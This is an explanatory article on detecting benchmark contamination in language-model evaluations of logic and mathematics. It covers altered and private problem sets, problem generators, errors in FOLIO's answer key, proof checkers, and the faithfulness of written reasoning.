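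On average, models lost slightly more of their score in translation than in the original language, although the paper also cites larger losses in the original language as a sign of contamination. On MMLU, written in English, models lost 56.9% of their score in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the exam questions, written in Spanish, they lost 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

Among the logic datasets, only AR-LSAT has options that an evaluator could replace this way. The change would make many of its questions harder. When a question asks which arrangement could be true, a test-taker can stop after finding one that satisfies the rules. But if the correct option is "none of the others", the test-taker has to find a violation in each of the other four.

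### New constants in competition problems

In mathematics, an evaluator can often change the answer by changing a number. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates and provides programs that produce new versions of 100 of them. For 37 problems, the programs change constants as well as variable names, which usually changes the answer. For the other 63, they change only the names and wording, so the answer stays the same.

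One of the altered problems is to count the points in a grid that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The original uses coordinates from 0 to 2011 and has the answer 10,053. The altered version uses coordinates up to 4680 and has the answer 23,398. Both answers fit the formula 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate. A model that has memorized only "10,053" will fail the altered version, but one that has memorized the worked solution can insert the new number without deriving anything.

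To simulate contamination, Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned a model and compared its accuracy before and after:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 original problems | 23% | 80% |
| New versions | 12% | 33% |

The gap grew from 11 to 47 points after fine-tuning, so the new versions exposed most of the inflation, but not all of it. Accuracy on the new versions also rose by 21 points, which could reflect remembered answers to the 63 reworded problems, remembered methods or a real improvement. The 11-point gap before fine-tuning could mean that the model had already been trained on some of the originals or that the new versions were harder.

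Gulati and colleagues tested 19 models on five fresh sets of variations each. Every model scored lower on the variations than on the original problems, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The size of the drop is less clear for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points, or 46.8% of the model's score, but that percentage is based on its score on all 522 original problems, not on the 100 that match the variations. The results section gives the decline as 17%.

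### Explaining a gap, or its absence

A gap after an alteration can have several causes, and an evaluator can check for most of them without access to the training data:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Recall of the old answer | Does the model give the old answer more often than it makes the same error on new problems of that form? |
| Belief bias | Does the gap also appear on newly written problems, with nonsense words scoring in between? |
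| Unfamiliar question form | Does the gap shrink after a few solved examples in the new form? |
| Faulty new label | Do several strong models agree on the same "wrong" answer, and does a person who rereads the problem agree with them? |
| Harder problem | Do models that are probably clean also do worse? |

Solved examples can greatly raise a model's accuracy on altered problems. In the base-9 task, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 39% to 88% after it had seen 16 worked additions, while its base-10 accuracy stayed near 100%. A few examples therefore closed much of the gap between the two bases. An evaluator who gives such examples for altered logic problems should take them from other stories and include every label. Otherwise, the examples may just teach the model to answer "uncertain".

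Faulty labels can produce a gap even for a perfect reasoner. If 5% of the new labels are wrong, it will score 95%.

If there is no gap and the new labels differ from the old ones, the model probably didn't rely on remembered labels, at least not on many of the problems. It may still have seen the originals and learned a method from them that also works on the altered versions, as with 5N − 2. In that case, changing the number again won't help, and the evaluator would have to change the rule for the spiral so that the formula no longer holds. The equivalent for the Mia problem would be to change how the premises connect, for example by making reading music sufficient for being a violinist instead of necessary. The label would remain "uncertain", but for a different reason, because the only link between Mia's mood and whether she reads music would run in the direction that the premises don't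 allow.

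## Private and newly generated problems

Changing a public problem usually leaves part of it intact, and a model may recognize that part. Evaluators can avoid this by using problems the model is unlikely to have seen because they are unpublished or newly generated by a program. A much higher score on public problems than on these could then indicate contamination, but only if the two sets are equally hard and their answer keys are equally accurate. In one comparison with FOLIO, the models did better on the private set, partly because FOLIO's answer key contains errors.

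### A private set with higher scores than FOLIO

In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate English sentences into first-order logic. Their private set has 159 sentences about arrangements of cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra. These come from the Grade Grinder Corpus, a collection of students' answers to exercises in the textbook *Language, Proof and Logic*. The corpus's owners shared the files with the researchers but have never published them. The public set has 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training stories.

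In earlier tests, models had to invent their own predicates, which made the answers hard to grade because one model might write "country in the EU" as a single predicate and another as two, and both could be right. Brunello and colleagues therefore gave the models a list of predicates with their meanings. The solver Z3 compared the model's formula φ′ with the reference formula φ by checking whether ¬(φ ↔ φ′) could be true in any situation. If it couldn't, the formulas were equivalent and the answer counted as correct.

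Four models, all now several generations old, translated each sentence five times without seeing solved examples:

| Model | Private set | FOLIO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 73% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% | 11 points |

The models scored lower on FOLIO than on the private set, which is the opposite of what contamination would predict. FOLIO's training sentences are online together with their formulas, so a model that had memorized them should do better on FOLIO. The gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for o3-mini is only about 4 points. Still, the result doesn't show that the models had never seen FOLIO. If exposure had raised o3-mini's FOLIO score by 5 points while harder sentences and faulty references lowered it by 19, the gap would be the same 14 points.

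It is unclear whether the private set is harder than FOLIO. In the extended version of *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), the private formulas have 2.6 logical operators on average, compared with 1.8 in FOLIO, and 19% of them have at least four, compared with 3% of FOLIO's. But the private sentences all use the same small vocabulary of shapes, sizes and positions, while FOLIO's everyday prose is more ambiguous.

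Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that an easy sentence can have a complex formula. As indirect evidence that their private sentences are not easy, they note that embedding models had trouble matching the sentences to their formulas. But in four of six comparisons, these models did slightly better on the private set than on FOLIO.

The private set may also not be fully private. Its exercises come from a published textbook, so a model may have been trained on some of the sentences, or on solutions that students posted online, even if its training data did not include the corpus.

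### Choosing and ranking formulas

Brunello and colleagues added two tasks that are harder to solve from memory because a program generates most of the options at test time. In the selection task, the model has to choose the formula closest in meaning to a given sentence. The options are the correct formula and up to eight altered copies, each with one changed connective, quantifier or negation.

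In the ranking task, the model orders up to seven formulas from most to least similar. For "Every violinist reads music", they might be:

| Formula | How it relates to the sentence | Correct place |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x(Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x)) | Original translation | Top two |
| ∀x(¬Violinist(x) ∨ ReadsMusic(x)) | Equivalent | Top two |
| ∃x(Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x)) | Altered | Middle |
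| ∀x(Violinist(x) ∧ ReadsMusic(x)) | Altered | Middle |
| ∀x(Violinist(x) → ¬ReadsMusic(x)) | Altered | Middle |
| ¬∀x(Violinist(x) → ReadsMusic(x)) | Negation | Bottom two |
| ∃x(Violinist(x) ∧ ¬ReadsMusic(x)) | Negation, rewritten | Bottom two |

A random order would get both ends right once in 210 tries on average. Some of the mistakes may be due to the fifth formula, which means that no violinist reads music. Many people would call this more opposed to the sentence than its plain negation, that some violinist doesn't read music, although the prompt tells the model to put the negation last.

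| Model | Selection, private | Selection, FOLIO | Ranking, private | Ranking, FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 89% | 32% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 92% | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% | 94% | 57% | 66% |

When a program turned the formulas back into English, the selection scores barely changed and the ranking scores fell slightly.

On the selection task, o3-mini's gap shrank from 14 points to 5. Brunello and colleagues expected this, because a slightly wrong reference formula may still be the best option on the list. On the ranking task, the other three models did 9 to 12 points *better* on FOLIO. Contamination could explain this, but so could FOLIO's simpler formulas. A simple statement such as Violinist(Mia) can be altered in only a few ways, so the model has fewer formulas to rank.

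Brunello and colleagues conclude that the models, and o3-mini in particular, understand the logic of the sentences rather than relying on leaked pairs of sentences and formulas. The near-perfect selection scores on the private set are good evidence for this. The FOLIO scores are weaker evidence, because the correct option there is FOLIO's own formula, which a model could recognize.

### Errors in FOLIO's answer key

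Brunello and colleagues also inspected the 302 FOLIO premises that both OpenAI models had gotten "wrong" in all five attempts. In 93 of them, the reference formula was wrong, which is about 6% of all 1,565 premises. For "Each building is tall", the reference formula means that no building is tall. For "Some musicians love music", it is

∃x(Musician(x) → Love(x, music)).

An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so one person who isn't a musician makes this formula true, even if every musician hates music. The formula o3-mini gave, with ∧ in place of →, was correct.

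The 22 known errors that *LINC* lists in FOLIO's validation set amount to about 11% of its problems. FOLIO's creators divided the stories at random, so Brunello and colleagues expect a similar rate in the training set. Suppose that o3-mini translates 94% of FOLIO's sentences correctly, as it did with the private ones, and that every faulty reference costs it a point:

| Faulty references | Expected score | Share of the 14-point gap explained |
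|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 88% | 6 points |
| 11% | 0.94 × 0.89 ≈ 84% | 10 points |

The 6% figure is better to use here. The 11% figure counts whole problems, which have several premises each. Besides the eight problems with contradictory labels, it includes 4 in which a formula has unbalanced parentheses and 10 in which the number of formulas doesn't match the number of premises. Twelve of these 14 come in runs of three consecutive problems, so they probably belong to four stories.

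The 302 inspected premises also include nearly all of o3-mini's failures, so few other faulty references can have lowered its score. Removing the 93 faulty items would raise its FOLIO score from 80% to about 85%, still 9 points below its score on the private set.

Incomplete references may explain some of the rest. For the sentence "In 2016, a new television series named Westworld debuted on HBO", the reference records only that Westworld debuted in 2016. o3-mini added that Westworld is a television series, so Z3 found the formulas different. This would rarely matter in FOLIO's normal use, because another premise may supply the missing fact. Brunello and colleagues don't say how many such cases they found.

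Canoğlu and Qara left out all 22 problems. That may be more than necessary for a test of labels alone, since a missing parenthesis in a formula doesn't make the label wrong.

### Faulty answers as a test of recall

A model that reproduced FOLIO's answer key from memory would repeat the key's errors and get credit for them. On the 93 faulty items, neither OpenAI model gave the reference formula in any of its five attempts, so neither was reproducing the key for these sentences.

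This doesn't rule out recitation elsewhere. Brunello and colleagues looked for errors only where the models disagreed with the answer key, so they would have missed any faulty formula that o3-mini reproduced. If 11% of the reference formulas were faulty, there would be about 172, and most of the 79 not yet found would be among o3-mini's "correct" answers. That would be suspicious, although a model can also make the same natural mistake as a human annotator. If the true rate is close to 6%, o3-mini reproduced almost none of the faulty formulas. An evaluator could find out by checking a random sample of the answers Z3 marked correct.

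The evidence also concerns only formulas, and a model could memorize FOLIO's labels without memorizing any formulas. The 93 sentences come from the training stories, so they provide no evidence about the validation problems that evaluators normally use.

### How a generator makes a problem

Programs can produce new problems faster than people can, usually in three steps. The program first chooses a logical structure at random, such as "every A is a B, no B is a C, m is an A", with the question "is m a C?" A solver then works out the answer, here "false". Finally, templates replace the letters with words. Replacing A, B and C with violinists, music readers and bored people gives the Mia problem. The Knights and Knaves generator works in a similar way.

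The solver protects against the kind of error found in FOLIO's handwritten answer key, but someone still has to check the English, as with rewritten problems.

### DivLogicEval

Most generated logic problems sound alike because they use few words and templates. *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording by replacing the letters in statements such as "if A or B, then C" with whole sentences from SNLI and MNLI, two public datasets of everyday sentence pairs. Its generator combines several of these statements, and a solver sorts the possible answers into those that follow and those that don't. The generator discards answers that follow from a single statement, so the tested model has to combine at least two.

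The combined sentences are unrelated, so general knowledge is of little use. An invented example is "If a man is surfing or the report is late, then two dogs are asleep." The 900 test questions contain 6,748 different words, compared with 1,140 in the FOLIO test set that Chung and colleagues measured and 108 in a version of PrOntoQA.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.2%, but only 12.3% when it had to choose the right answer in each of four orderings of the options. It scored 39.1% when the problems used letters in place of sentences, so the strange wording accounts for some of the difficulty. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 51.3%, but on only 40 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points. Four graduate students screened for skill in logic averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't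 be used to judge current models.

Chung and colleagues ran two contamination checks. In one, GPT-3.5 reproduced the exact text of a hidden wrong option only 0.2% of the time. This is reassuring but not surprising, since the questions were new.

The other check was whether knowing the source sentences helps. They trained the small open model Llama 2 7B further on the public datasets that had supplied the sentences:

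| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 41.1% | 53.8% |
| DivLogicEval | 26.9% | 28.1% |

The 1.2-point rise on DivLogicEval is small enough to be chance. But the model started barely above guessing, and a model that can't do the task may be unable to benefit from familiar sentences. The experiment also didn't expose the model to any DivLogicEval questions or answers, so it doesn't show how much a leak of the benchmark itself would raise scores.

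### BeyondBench

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) released a generator for 44 kinds of problem, from simple arithmetic to a "hard" group that includes Boolean satisfiability, Sudoku and logic grid puzzles like ZebraLogic's. If a problem has several solutions, the program lists them all and accepts any. It also shrinks problems whose answers would exceed the model's output limit.

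Their main argument against contamination is the number of possible problems. If a generator can produce 10¹⁵ different problems and a training set contains at most 10¹² of them, the chance that a new problem is already there is at most

10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is convincing for large puzzles, but less so for some smaller ones. The count covers combinations of settings and random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices), and two seeds can produce the same problem. For satisfiability problems, one passage gives a minimum of 10¹² possible problems, although a table gives more than 10³⁰ for every hard task. With 10¹², the upper limit on the probability would be 1, which is true of any probability.

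Many of the differently worded problems are also semantic duplicates. Swapping the digits in a Sudoku or renaming the pegs in the disk-moving puzzle Tower of Hanoi changes the text but not the puzzle. Srivastava and colleagues say they protect only against memorization of exact problems. They regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as the ability they want to measure.

They tested 101 models. These are some of the results:

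| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| o3 | 97.3% | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 54.3% | 29.1% |

None of these models is still current. GPT-5's results include runs with tools, and its overall accuracy fell by 16.8% without them, so the comparison with the other models isn't quite fair.

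Srivastava and colleagues argue that older benchmarks overestimate reasoning, because models that score above 90% on GSM8K get about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But their comparison uses the hard group of tasks, and a Sudoku is not equivalent to a school mathematics problem. Size alone can also produce a large gap, as models that solved 80–90% of four-by-four Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine ones. To look for contamination, an evaluator would have to generate new problems of the same type and size as the public ones.

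### Keeping the problems unseen

Private problems, like public ones, can end up in training data when they are used to test a closed model. Brunello and colleagues turned off training on their data in OpenAI's settings, but if a company trains on the problems anyway, the set can no longer serve as a private test of its next model.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Researchers discovered the faults in FOLIO because anyone can download it. Similar faults in a private set would lower every model's score, and readers could not tell. As a reasonable compromise, Brunello and colleagues describe the private set in detail and publish invented examples in the same style, and other researchers can ask the owners for access.

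If evaluators aren't careful, a public generator can give developers exact copies of the test as well as practice problems. Srivastava and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, in all their experiments, and their program is free to download. Anyone who runs it with the same seed and settings should get the same problems, so the published results in effect come from a fixed public test set. A developer could train on that set by accident by generating practice problems with the same seed.

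An evaluator can prevent this by choosing a new seed and keeping it secret until after the test. A new seed doesn't help with task familiarity, since the new problems will have the same form as the practice ones. To address familiarity, the evaluator has to hold back part of the generator, such as a form of argument or a type of clue that the public version never produces.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

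If public problems leak into training data, one might expect models to reach the top of public benchmarks sooner. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

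S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, S, which is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high. The index was similar for public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that keeping a test private is not enough to prevent saturation.

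However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even a result with none of the four saturated would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected a difference.

The index also depends heavily on the sample size used to calculate it. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, which treats 1,000 questions as about 32. If the best model scores 90% on 1,000 questions and the fifth best scores 86%, the index is 0.79, which is high. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.0005, which is very low. When they switched to the actual number, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

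Saturation is also different from contamination, since models may reach the top of a benchmark by mastering the task, whether or not anyone has published the problems. The study's results for generated problems are unclear too. Template-based benchmarks were not significantly different from the others, and the fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were also fairly new.

A more direct test would compare public and private problems from the same source. FOLIO's owners could do this with its validation and test sets, if the test set has stayed private. Because the split was random, the two sets should on average be equally difficult and have the same share of faulty answers, which was not true of FOLIO and the textbook exercises. A clearly higher score on the validation set would then be good evidence of exposure.

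## From test scores to claims about reasoning

An evaluator who reports that a model scored 85% on FOLIO may want to support any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the right answers to these problems | The score and a correct answer key | Faulty labels |
| It solves new problems of the same type | A similar score on unseen problems that are equally hard | Exposure to the test problems |
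| It applies the rules of inference whatever the content | Similar scores when the same arguments are about familiar, false and nonsensical things | Belief bias, or practice on only a few forms of argument |
| It reasons well in general | Good results on many kinds of problem that it hasn't practiced | Practice on those kinds of problem |

A score on a public dataset directly supports only a claim about how well the model answers those particular problems. That claim holds even if the dataset is completely contaminated, because a model that has memorized all 204 labels still gives the right answers. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim. For instance, Brunello and colleagues conclude that their models understand the logic of sentences, which is a claim about inference on any subject, but their private sentences are all about cubes and similar shapes.

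### Practice on the task or exposure to the test

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, separates two kinds of exposure. "Dataset contamination" means that the training data included the test problems or near-duplicates of them. "Task contamination" means that the training data included the benchmark's training examples. Task contamination overlaps with task familiarity, which also covers practice problems from other sources.

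They illustrate the effect of practice with school mathematics questions. A model that has seen three questions may still need to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. They define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the model has found so far. A model could answer "false" to the Mia problem through such a search, by reciting a text it has seen, or by associating musicians with not being bored.

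Nwadike and colleagues write that exposure to the test problems and practice on problems of the same type can both inflate benchmark performance. If the score is used only to claim that a model can solve new problems of that type, only exposure to the test problems can inflate it. Practice undermines only claims about deduction with other content or about reasoning in general.

The 10,001st question is also an illustration, not a measurement. Practice can teach a method as well as a pattern, as when GPT-4o mini got better at unseen Knights and Knaves puzzles while it memorized others. Pattern completion is also of little use on some puzzles. Nwadike and colleagues cite theoretical work indicating that transformers, the design behind most language models, can do only limited sequential computation before each token. A transformer would therefore have to write out intermediate steps to carry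 out a long search, even in a familiar format. A ZebraLogic grid with six houses and six attributes probably requires such a search, while a FOLIO story with a few premises often doesn't.

### GPT-4 and the proofs in miniF2F

Evaluators who can't inspect a model's training data often use indirect evidence to argue that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. *An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually full set of such arguments. Its system, COPRA, uses GPT-4, now many generations old, to try to prove the 244 test problems of miniF2F in the proof assistant Lean. COPRA asks GPT-4 for one proof step at a time. Lean runs the step and returns either what remains to be proved or an error message, and COPRA includes this response in the next prompt. COPRA also keeps a list of failed steps and backtracks when it gets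 stuck.

| Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole proof in one attempt | 33 (13.5%) |
| GPT-4, whole proof, up to 60 attempts | 39 (16.0%) |
| COPRA, up to 60 queries | 65 (26.6%) |
| The same, with a search of Lean's mathematics library | 71 (29.1%) |
| The same, with informal proofs by GPT-4 and up to 100 queries | 75 (30.7%) |

Thakur and colleagues argue that if GPT-4 had memorized the proofs, it would have done better when asked for them directly. This is good evidence that it couldn't recite Lean proofs of the 42 or more problems that only COPRA solved. It doesn't apply to the 33 that GPT-4 proved in one attempt, and it doesn't rule out partial memory. If GPT-4 remembered how a proof goes but got the name of one lemma wrong, Lean would reject the whole proof, but COPRA would show GPT-4 the error and let it try again. This feedback could help GPT-4 finish a proof it partly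 remembered as well as one it was working out.

Their next argument is that the miniF2F repository contained Lean proofs of only 80 of the 244 problems. For the other 164, there was no official proof to copy. Their figures also allow a comparison that they don't make, between COPRA and ReProver, a system that other researchers had fine-tuned on proofs from Lean's library:

| System | Problems with a proof in the repository (80) | Problems without one (164) |
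|---|---|---|
| COPRA | 56 (70%) | 19 (12%) |
| ReProver | 47 (59%) | 14 (9%) |

A likelier explanation for COPRA's results than contamination is that people had written proofs of the easier problems first. ReProver shows nearly the same pattern, although it is less likely to have learned from the repository. Of the 80 published proofs, 25 consist of a single simple command, and COPRA proved all 25 of those problems.

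The model could still have seen solutions to the 164 problems without a Lean proof. Many come from mathematics competitions, and when discussing other systems, Thakur and colleagues say that a language model has probably seen correct proofs of miniF2F problems in ordinary English. Turning a remembered solution into a Lean proof takes a different skill from finding the solution.

They also point out that COPRA's prompts look unlike any published text. Each prompt describes the current state of the proof, and only the first contains the original theorem. GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on such states paired with the right next steps, so it probably wasn't reproducing memorized replies. But the first prompt often covers much of the proof, since the basic version of COPRA needed only 3.8 queries on average when it succeeded. Later prompts can also reveal the original problem. In one problem,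 n and 40 have a greatest common divisor of 10 and a least common multiple of 280, and the task is to prove that n is 70. After the first step of COPRA's proof, both facts and the goal are still in the prompt.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing COPRA's 75 proofs with the published ones. Twenty-two were identical, but 17 of these were single commands such as "norm_num", which makes Lean do the arithmetic and which most users would try early. COPRA also proved 17 problems whose published proofs were longer or more complex. For these problems, none of COPRA's proofs matched the published version and only four began with the same command, so GPT-4 was not reproducing the repository's proofs there.

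Excluding the 17 identical single-command proofs, Thakur and colleagues count about 91% of the remaining proofs as new. That count includes 19 proofs with no published version to compare. Without those, the share is 34 of 39, or 87%. None of these comparisons would detect a proof that differs from the published Lean version but follows a solution the model read in English.

### Lemmas that nobody had published

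In *Large Lemma Miners*, a newer study of hardware verification, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) argue that the answers were never published. They asked GPT-5 and five Claude models to help prove properties of circuit designs by induction. Such a proof shows that a property holds at the start and that no step of the circuit can break it.

A true property can fail the check on steps. For example, a register that starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each clock tick, and returns to 0 after 6 never contains 7. But the check also considers values the register never reaches, such as 5, which would be followed by 7. The proof works once somebody adds the lemma that the value is always even.

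The models proposed lemmas, and a solver searched them for a set that completed the proof. With feedback from the solver, at least one of the six models succeeded on 98 of 109 tasks. The system solved 27 of 31 tasks that at least one of three leading verification tools had failed to prove within ten minutes, so not all of the lemmas were obvious.

Peled and colleagues acknowledge that some of the designs have been public long enough to be in the models' training data, but they know of no published lemmas for those designs. Several of the collections were made for a different purpose, so their creators had no need to supply lemmas. The models are therefore unlikely to have recalled ready-made answers, but this can't be ruled out because nobody can search all of their training data.

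The argument is weaker for the short C programs that Peled and colleagues translated into circuit designs. These programs come from a benchmark for a similar task, and the researchers acknowledge that solutions may be online. Together, the models solved all 31 tasks based on C programs and 82% of the 60 others, excluding tasks used as examples in prompts. Exposure to solutions could explain the difference, but the C programs may have been easier.

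Results on variants of some C programs are no more decisive. The models handled swapped variable names and different constants, but they struggled when a variant needed an extra lemma, for example because a number could overflow. They may have memorized the old lemmas, or these variants may just have been harder.

### What a proof checker settles

Eighteen of the 109 tasks were also in the pool of worked examples for the prompts. The models copied the lemmas they had been shown, and the solver accepted them because a copied proof is as valid as an original one. A machine-checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows and, unlike a correct FOLIO label, rules out a lucky guess, but it doesn't show where the model got the proof.

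A dispute over a result about fluids shows that these questions are separate. OpenAI's internal model proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. Scientific American reports that the proof is almost certainly correct because it was checked in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The allegation, if true, would not make the Lean proof any less valid.

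A proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives. In miniF2F, the formal statements often disagreed with the English problems until Ospanov and colleagues corrected both. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026. It treats the match between the formal statement and the original problem as something to confirm separately, even for the 42% of results that came with a complete Lean proof.

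The papers accompanying a formal proof can also claim more than the checked theorem establishes. In December 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof that there is a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, meaning a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six papers released with the proof also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which the checked theorem does not cover.

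### Problems with no published solution

The strongest evidence against recall comes from problems that nobody had solved. One is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) announced a proof by one of the company's models.

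*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, states that mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 and that the model proved the conjecture in every dimension. The key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and a Lean version was ready a day after the proof. The model may well have learned from the earlier partial results, but it could not have recalled a general proof that didn't yet exist.

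This reasoning works only if the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The maintainer of the database that listed them soon pointed out that the model had found published solutions (Live in the Future, 2026). A problem can be listed as open because the maintainer hasn't come across the solution.

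Proofs of new theorems can also contain memorized parts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) includes a better bound on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and an example of a group that is not sofic. Mathematicians had wondered whether every group is sofic. Howlett writes in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper, and that the key step of the group-theory proof combines ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* infers from similar passages that OpenAI's models were trained on the uncited sphere-packing paper.

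So the model had probably seen important pieces of both proofs. But the earlier papers didn't contain the new theorems, and fitting known ideas together is a large part of ordinary mathematics. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers behind the group-theory result, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". Both proofs combine recall and inference, much as Wu and colleagues suspected GPT-4's answers to altered problems did.

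### Why a new theorem doesn't validate a FOLIO score

The new proofs show what the strongest systems can do, but they help little in interpreting a FOLIO score, partly because the score usually comes from a different model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model, while the FOLIO scores that Canoğlu and Qara report come mostly from lighter, cheaper models.

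Failures also count differently in the two kinds of result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 results represent about 9% of them. A single proof of a famous conjecture is remarkable however many other attempts fail, whereas a benchmark score is an average over every problem. Each published result also took about three hours of computing on average at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, far more than an evaluator would normally spend on a FOLIO problem.

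A model that can prove new theorems may also have seen every label in FOLIO. But the more unseen problems a model can solve, the less exposure can add to its score. If a model solves 97% of unseen problems and has seen half the benchmark, perfect memory of that half adds at most 1.5 points. If it solves only 70%, the same exposure can add 15 points. An evaluator who uses this argument needs evidence of how well the same model, with the same settings, solves unseen problems like FOLIO's.

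The theorems are better evidence for the claim about general reasoning, but people disagree about them too. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its procedure. He thinks the system could be a real step toward general intelligence, or could depend on Lean and synthetic training data and have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where software can check the answers.

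One earlier result counts against the narrowest version of this objection. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. But the result is a mathematical proof, so to support a claim about reasoning in general, an evaluator would also need results from subjects where no program can check the answer.

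### Written reasoning steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but these steps may not show whether the model deduced the answer or remembered it. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge the steps as well as the answer. They call steps *valid* if each one is correct and the steps fit together, and *faithful* if they reflect what the model actually relied on.

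Software can check whether the steps of a logical proof are valid, but a model can produce valid steps even when it relies on recall. It might have memorized the label "false" for the Mia problem and then written four correct lines to justify it. It might also have memorized the lines themselves, since P-FOLIO contains written proofs for FOLIO's conclusions.

To test faithfulness, Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should affect the answer. An evaluator could replace the line "Mia reads music" with "Mia doesn't read music" and let the model continue. If it now answers "uncertain", it was probably using that line. If it still answers "false", it may be reproducing a memorized label, or it may have detected that the new line contradicts the premises. The test also requires editing the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model.

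Research from 2025 is mixed on how faithful models' explanations are. Nwadike and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, in which longer explanations were not necessarily more transparent. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many tests are too strict because they require the model to mention everything that influenced it. Measured faithfulness can be substantially higher under other criteria. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness in each case rather than assume it.

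Written steps are most useful for detecting recall when they contain information that the problem doesn't. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter missing from the task description. The equivalent in logic would be a model listing "Mia is a violinist" as a premise when the altered Mia problem states only that she isn't bored. A single slip could be a careless reading, but repeated slips that match the original premises would be strong evidence of recall. Their absence is much weaker evidence against recall, because a model can use a remembered answer without mentioning it.

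The length of a model's reasoning could help detect recall even when the company hides the text. Lin and colleagues counted o1-preview's hidden tokens on ZebraLogic without reading them. An evaluator could generate new puzzles of the same size as the public ones and compare how many tokens the model uses before each correct answer. If the model solved the public six-by-six grids with a small fraction of the tokens it needed for new ones, recall would be the natural explanation. For FOLIO's short problems, which a strong model can often solve in a few steps anyway, the difference would probably be too small to notice.
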